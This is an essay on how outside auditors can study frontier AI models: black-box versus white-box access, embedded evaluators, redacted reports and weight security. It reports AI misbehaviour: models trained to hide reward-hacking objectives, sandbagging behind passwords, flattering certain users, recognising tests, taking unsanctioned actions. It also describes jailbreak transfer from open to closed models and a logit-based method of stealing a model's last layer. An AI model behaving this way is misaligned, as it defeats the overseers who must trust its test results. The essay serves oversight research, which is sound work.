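Black-box tests can also reveal a fault but can't show that there isn't one. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might slant its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who sees only the answers can look for a slant in them, but one who sees the model's internal activity can check whether it contains any information about the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base a slant on. Finding no such information would be much stronger evidence than a set of balanced answers, although the auditor's detector may have been too weak to pick it up.

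An auditor without access to the weights can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it, which matters because anyone who stole the model could run it without the filter. The auditor can't rely on the model's explanations either, because language models often give reasons that don't match how they arrived at an answer. And a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

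Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, training data and the results of the company's own tests, partly so that auditors can concentrate on what the company hasn't tried. They take the risk of leaks seriously. They say that copying the weights is the only thing an auditor can't do without unrestricted access to them, because a developer could in principle let outsiders run every other technique on the developer's machines.

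Researchers who work on the developer's machines still depend on the developer's goodwill, and a copy of the weights would free them from it. Companies update and retire their models, and they can close a researcher's account. Charnock and colleagues point out that other people can repeat an experiment only if they have lasting access to the same version of the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box methods work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and test the system as people will use it. The last advantage depends on the model behaving the same way for auditors as for other users, which a model that recognises tests may not do.

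Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need time as well as access to the model. Someone with full access for a week may learn less than someone with ordinary access for two months, because it takes time to design new tests and rerun failed ones.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that tested these arguments. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

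The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, if a reward model gave higher scores to answers with bullet points, a model with this objective would add bullet points whether or not they helped the reader. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit known biases and not to reveal that it was doing so.

Four teams tried to find a model's objective without being told what it was. The three that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth could only send the model questions through an online service, and did not find it.

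The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result is weaker support for white-box access than it looks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which look for meaning in a model's internal activity) and analysis of the training data, and that success relied heavily on samples of that data. No team had the weights without the data or the data without the weights, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

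Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access.

The experiment also can't show how well auditors would detect a fault that nobody planted. Marks and colleagues knew that their model had a hidden objective, so they could confirm when a team had found it. The auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may stop too early or report a problem in a harmless model.

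### When looking inside helped

Later experiments tested some of what Marks and colleagues could not, with mixed results for white-box access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

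The second team had 160 hours to study five models. It could question them and read their internal activity, but not train them. It classified one correctly, missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

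Black-box methods, which examine only a model's outputs, failed to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their poor answers looked natural. Detectors that read the models' internal activity did better, but double negatives set off false alarms. Fine-tuning was the most useful method, and a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

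Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few for reliable statistics. The auditors also had more time by the second attempt, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the extra correct answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, and the results were unfavourable to white-box tools. The researchers made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four different ways. The auditor, an AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

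With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as raw text, raised this to 58%. None of the white-box tools did as well. They helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on those trained most thoroughly against confession. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

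For one planted behaviour, a black-box method worked better than the white-box tools. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent notice this. The black-box tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

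But an ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, so a paying customer might not be able to repeat the audit. "Black-box" access in this experiment included much more than most outsiders get. The agent was also a fairly weak model, and it often had the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that access to internals helps much without better methods for interpreting them.

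In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured to what extent extra data could make up for less access. They trained lie detectors on four open-weight models and scored each detector by how often it ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector had | Average score |
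|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal activity | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to a single layer therefore helped slightly more than having thirty times as much data. Access to further layers added almost nothing, which suggests that a developer could satisfy some auditors without showing them much of the model.

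The detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, even with full access. For one kind of lie, more access made the detectors worse, and on two of the models they ended up at about chance. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of one type of lie. This is a serious limitation for alignment research, because researchers can't supply training examples of a kind of deception they haven't discovered.

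A separate test examined whether an auditor could tell that a company had cheated by returning the model's answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data was available. Access to the model's internal activity raised the average score to about 0.7. The models were tiny classifiers, so the numbers won't carry over to a chatbot, though the problem might. An outsider who sees only answers has to trust the company about where they came from.

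Black-box audits also have trouble detecting the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warn about in their work on AI-enabled coups. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), what the auditors knew beforehand ranged from only the idea that models can have hidden objectives to nearly everything about the planted one. Auditors usually get such information from the developer, which would be unlikely to share it if it had planted the loyalty itself.

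### Studying an open model instead

Taylor, Sheshadri, Goyal and their colleagues all experimented on open-weight models, so outside researchers may not need closed ones. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further on some tasks.

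Methods developed on open models carry over well to closed ones. A researcher can develop a lie detector or a new kind of test on an open model and publish it, and developers of closed models can then apply it to their own. Some attacks carry over directly. According to Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's weights to find a prompt that bypassed its safeguards, then trying the same prompt on the closed models.

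Findings about how one model behaves apply much less well to other models. In the experiment on lies, detectors given only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from Mistral. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the access an auditor needs for one model may be wrong for another. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took far more unsanctioned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference depends partly on how many runs each model had, but a researcher who had studied only one of them would have predicted the other's behavior poorly.

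This is to be expected, because much of a model's character comes from post-training, which differs from company to company. Kimi K3 may match a closed model at office work, but Moonshot AI trained it with different examples and rewards. If Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly leads it to treat real computers as part of a simulation, the cause lies in Mythos 5 or its training. Outside researchers can look for the same habit in Kimi K3, but finding it wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 has it, and they couldn't take its absence as reassurance about Mythos 5.

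Researchers can plant a fault in an open model to study it, as most of these experiments did. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because a short burst of extra training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. They also found that tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another. Nobody knows which way of planting a fault is closest to how misalignment would arise in a frontier model, and it is hard to see how outsiders could find out without studying such a model.

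Open models also usually come without their training data, which seems to have mattered most in Anthropic's experiment. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without the data, a researcher who has the weights, which the losing team lacked, still can't look up what the model learned from.

Open models also arrive some months after the most capable closed ones. If the most dangerous alignment failures appear first in the most capable models, researchers who study only open models will find them too late to warn anyone. Open models are useful for developing audits, but studying them is a poor substitute for auditing the model that a company is about to release or already uses internally.

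### Leaving the work to the companies' own staff

The people best placed to study a closed model work for its developer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the model's owner as the typical investigator with full access, and a regulator or outside response team as the typical investigator with access only to outputs. Some company researchers do excellent work and publish results that embarrass their employer. Anthropic's staff set up the hidden-objective experiment. They later reran the Mythos 5 break-in and reached a harsher conclusion than the company had at first.

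However, they are far fewer than the people who could examine an open model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month. Most people who download it just want to use it, but if even one download in 10,000 (an invented share) came from someone studying its safety, that would be more than 300 a month. In October, access for six METR employees to Anthropic's internal AI tools counted as a notable widening of outside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

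Variety among researchers matters more than their number, because colleagues who share tools and assumptions tend to overlook the same things. Anthropic, for example, had records of its own models hacking real companies but did not search those records until OpenAI announced a similar incident.

Staff are also not independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Many employees of AI companies own shares, and all of them depend on their salaries, so by Anthropic's standard they can't serve as independent evaluators. This matters even if employees are honest, because when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was with GPT-4o, the people who want to release the model have an advantage over a tester who only feels that something is off.

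A company also decides what its staff may publish. Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is good, but the second is harder to accept when the information bears on whether the model is safe. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular omission.

Even outside evaluators have trouble publishing freely. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, from two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals.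 Another person told Reuters that information companies want to protect can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how limited an outside investigation can be, even with far more access than an ordinary outside researcher would get. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they had to rely on records of what it had done and could not test why.

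Both companies have since begun to give some evaluators more access. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's four assessors still have less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Outside evaluators may not be impartial either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. These critics might suspect such evaluators of exaggerating the danger, while others might suspect evaluators chosen by a company of playing it down. These suspicions matter less with an open model, because anyone who doubts a finding can download the same weights and repeat the test.

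## Can outsiders study a model closely without the weights leaving the developer?

Outsiders can mostly do this. A developer can let them run almost any test on its own machines without giving them a copy of the model, and several outside groups worked this way in 2025 and 2026. But the developers decided how much those groups saw, and in one important case the public never saw most of the best evidence.

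Toby Shevlane described the general approach in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, people use a model through a channel that the developer controls, which limits what they can do with the model and stops them from copying or altering it. OpenAI's paid service for GPT-3 was an early example.

Such services suit customers better than researchers. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what researchers need and proposed interfaces designed for research. A researcher could use one to fine-tune a model, read and alter its internal activity, and compare it with versions from before post-training. The researcher would also know exactly which version produced each answer, and disclosing this would not weaken the developer's security.

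### How much a research interface gives away

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US-funded project based at Northeastern University, already lets researchers remotely record and change a large model's internal activity without owning the chips to run it. The models it hosts are open-weight, so the service is good evidence that this kind of access is technically workable, but not that it would keep a closed model's weights secret.

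Even token probabilities can reveal a small part of a model, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = last-layer weights × internal numbers

Suppose a model has 8,000 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each answer comes with 100,000 scores, one for each token, all calculated from the same 8,000 numbers. Someone who collects more than 8,000 sets of scores can calculate how many sets are independent, which gives the model's width, and then recover the last layer in a slightly scrambled form. That layer has 800 million weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

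An interface that returned more internal activity would leak more of the weights, because the same algebra works deeper in the model. If an attacker saw the 8,000 numbers going into a matrix multiplication and the 8,000 coming out, for 8,000 suitably varied tokens, they could solve for all 64 million weights in the matrix. But they would have to download at least as much data as those weights contain, so stealing a one-terabyte model this way would still take at least 1,000 days under an egress limit of one gigabyte a day.

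The limit would also slow down honest researchers. At two bytes per number, one layer's activity takes up 16 kilobytes per token, so a gigabyte covers 62,500 tokens. Goyal and colleagues trained their best lie detectors on 3,000 conversations. If each conversation had 500 tokens, one layer's activity would come to 24 gigabytes and take 24 days to download.

It would be much quicker to send the detector to the developer's machines and get back one score per conversation, a few kilobytes in all. Someone would have to check that the detector wasn't a disguised tool for theft. Researchers would also lose the chance to browse the raw data, where they often notice things they weren't looking for.

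Fine-tuning services let outsiders study how training changes a model without holding its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The altered model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes argued that AI should rule over people. Explaining this effect in GPT-4o took deeper access. OpenAI's researchers, who could examine the model's internal activity, later linked the effect to particular patterns in that activity.

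The main danger of allowing outsiders to fine-tune a model is misuse rather than theft. A researcher who is allowed to train a model on harmful examples can also train away its refusals, but a service that blocks such examples will block some good research. A developer could make an exception for vetted researchers and delete the altered models afterwards.

### Secret questions for a secret model

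Confidential computing, which hides data from whoever operates the machine, could also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without revealing the test questions, which the developer could otherwise use to train its next model. The developer sends in encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions. The hardware proves to both of them which program it is running, runs the test, and releases only the result. If the developer has registered a digital fingerprint of the weights beforehand, the evaluator can also be sure which model was tested.

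A thousand pass-or-fail marks contain 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, so even a test designed to steal the weights would leak almost nothing.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one. Frontier models need many chips working together, and current Nvidia chips leave the weights unencrypted in their own memory. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among their priorities and tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth, so both parts of the scheme still need work. Even when the hardware is ready, the scheme will suit fixed tests much better than open-ended research, because both sides have to approve every program before it runs.

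### Evaluators inside the building

A developer can also let outside researchers study the model on site, in a secure room where they use the company's computers under supervision and leave without any files. Lawyers in software disputes have long examined the other side's source code this way. METR's investigators had a similar arrangement during their six-day inquiry at OpenAI's offices, although they couldn't query the main model.

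An embedded evaluator stays longer and has much the same access as an employee. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. The six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Two weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for this kind of access. Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Testing then could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and evaluators cannot discover those by questioning the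 model.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims for evaluators to check:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it during internal use.
- Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

An outsider with only the finished model could test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Testing the other two requires training records and internal logs. None of these tests requires a copy of the weights to leave the developer.

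On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI checking the four claims, according to Mowshowitz. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

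People who spend months inside a company could leak its methods more easily than its weights. The company has to rely on contracts and trust to keep them from sharing what they learn, as it does with departing employees.

Critics doubt that evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation can hold it to account. When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

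Staffing is the easiest of these problems to fix. METR's *Updates* mentions about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Authority is much harder, because Anthropic can ask outside evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. Apollo Research accepts part of this criticism. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

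### Testers who work for governments

Government institutes with access to a model can study it using their own secret knowledge, for example about weapons. AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described further work with both institutes. AISI had tested versions of their models with safeguards removed, and OpenAI had also let AISI read the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another attack, the flaws would have let a hacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Neither company reported handing over any weights.

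Officials who test models also learn early what those models could do for their own government's hackers and spies. AISI's July incident showed that testers, too, can lose control of a model, even when its weights stay with the developer. The institutes test at the companies' invitation, so they have less power than a bank supervisor, although a dissatisfied government can apply pressure in other ways.

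### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For its review of the company's February 2026 report, METR also drew on evidence from its previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report.

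A company may also revise its report around the time of a review. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original review of the February report's section on automated research and an update that accounted for changes METR expected in the public version of the report.

The terms of outside reviews have varied a good deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. None of the four could block the report, but any of them could have quit without the public finding out. For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. They had agreed to older terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

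| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models, their raw reasoning and private data | Redact private information or quit silently | All four stayed, and METR noted the redactions it thought important |
| Review on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report | Veto or redact | Anthropic removed nothing and suggested minor changes |
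| Review on automated research, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact private information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Study of research acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact private information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had a full veto over the October review but removed nothing, while the study with the deepest access lost most of its best evidence. An evaluator who reads only a company's finished report has few secrets to reveal, so the right to publish freely matters most for evaluators with the most access.

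For the acceleration study, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

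METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it. This requires considerable trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

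A companion review gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the company's central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for stronger precautions at a doubled rate of progress, if automation plausibly caused much of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

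Cotra (2026), who works with METR, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra reasons that companies could then learn from one another, scientists outside the industry could take part, and readers could tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra concedes that trade secrets will always prevent full openness, and even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code. By this standard, the acceleration study provides a useful verdict but contributes little to science.

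METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it objected to redactions in the four-company pilot. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Readers could not detect these pressures from the redactions themselves. An outsider with a copy of the weights would have much less reason to hold back.

### A copy, a close look and the right to publish

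A developer may refuse a researcher a copy of the weights, deep access to the model, or permission to publish their findings. Protecting the weights directly justifies only the first refusal, though "security" can sound like a reason for all three.

| Restriction | Does preventing theft of the weights require it? | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| No copy of the weights | Yes, since every copy is another target | Commercial value |
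| No deep access | Rarely, if the work stays on the developer's machines | Trade secrets, misuse of unguarded versions, staff time |
| No freedom to publish | Only for details that would help a thief | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, legal duties |

LLaMA leaked after Meta gave copies to approved researchers, so a developer has good reason to refuse to give copies of a dangerous model even to people it trusts.

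The reasons for refusing deep access are weaker. A version without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, but a study of flattery or deception may not need that version. Supporting evaluators takes staff time, and METR thanked employees at all four companies in its pilot for substantial effort. But a company with enough staff to support its customers could presumably assign a few to its evaluators. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the training details that explain why a model misbehaves are often the ones a competitor would most want.

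Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. Some redactions protect the weights by withholding information that would be very useful to a thief, for example a list of the gaps in a company's access controls.

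Anthropic told METR that it wanted to redact confidential information from the acceleration study that could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety reason, because a rival that learned which methods work might build a dangerous model sooner and might guard it badly. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the public can't tell how much each reason counted. Neither reason has much to do with preventing weight theft, since a thief would gain little from knowing how fast the company's models are improving.

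Anthropic's policy requires reviewers in formal external reviews to say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them bear on a disagreement with the company. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewers and can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also covers what Apollo's evaluators may do with information that OpenAI employees tell them. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

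News coverage can easily make METR's arrangement with Anthropic look better than it is. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. That is an improvement on the terms of the October review. But Anthropic can still require some redactions, and a company can dismiss a conclusion much more easily when the supporting evidence is missing.

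### Is every visitor another way in?

The strictest security specialists might object to all of these arrangements, because each interface adds software that can be attacked and each visitor is another person to bribe or impersonate. Evaluators are also attractive targets, because one organisation may have access to several companies' unreleased models.

Attackers have already targeted at least one outside evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

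METR already had fairly strict defences. In February it had described six levels of confidentiality, physical login keys, and a list of approved programs for its computers (METR, 2026). It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the people evaluating a model can see its answers. These measures limit what a thief could take, but they did not prevent the exposed connection. A small non-profit is probably no harder to break into than the companies it evaluates.

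The best way to protect the weights while outsiders study a model is to keep the work on the developer's systems. Someone who broke into an outside evaluator such as METR could then steal notes, and perhaps a login, but not the weights. The developer can also cancel a login, as Anthropic did when contractors misused a key to Mythos Preview.

Six extra visitors add little to the insider risk at a company where many people already have access to the weights. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them, the invented figure used earlier, six more people would raise the chance of at least one willing thief from 7.2% to 7.8% in a group of 75, and would hardly change it in a group of 2,500. Most evaluators don't need that access, because they can use a model and record its activity without permission to read out the weights file.

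Visitors may also make a company safer. In October, after three weeks of testing, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. Such visits seem likely to remove more vulnerabilities than they add, provided the company fixes what the visitors find.

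### Researchers whom nobody invited

Most alignment researchers will never work inside an AI company, so they use ordinary accounts. Much safety testing involves getting around safeguards, which the companies' terms generally forbid. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may lose the account or, at worst, face a lawsuit.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for reporting flaws. Companies would also promise not to close researchers' accounts for such work, with independent bodies helping to decide who qualifies so that companies couldn't protect only researchers they favor.

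American law already gives outside researchers some protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and a test of whether a model deceives people may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought other things, such as the companies' own terms, were hindering the research.

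A safe harbour would weaken weight security very little. Criminals could pretend to be researchers, and a company often can't tell the two apart by their prompts, but it could keep its filters on. The safe harbour could also exclude anyone who tries to copy the weights or keeps a dangerous discovery from the developer, and it wouldn't give researchers deeper access than other customers have.

Invited reviewers' contracts limit what they can publish. Under Anthropic's policy, formal reviewers may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may publish other concerns, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.
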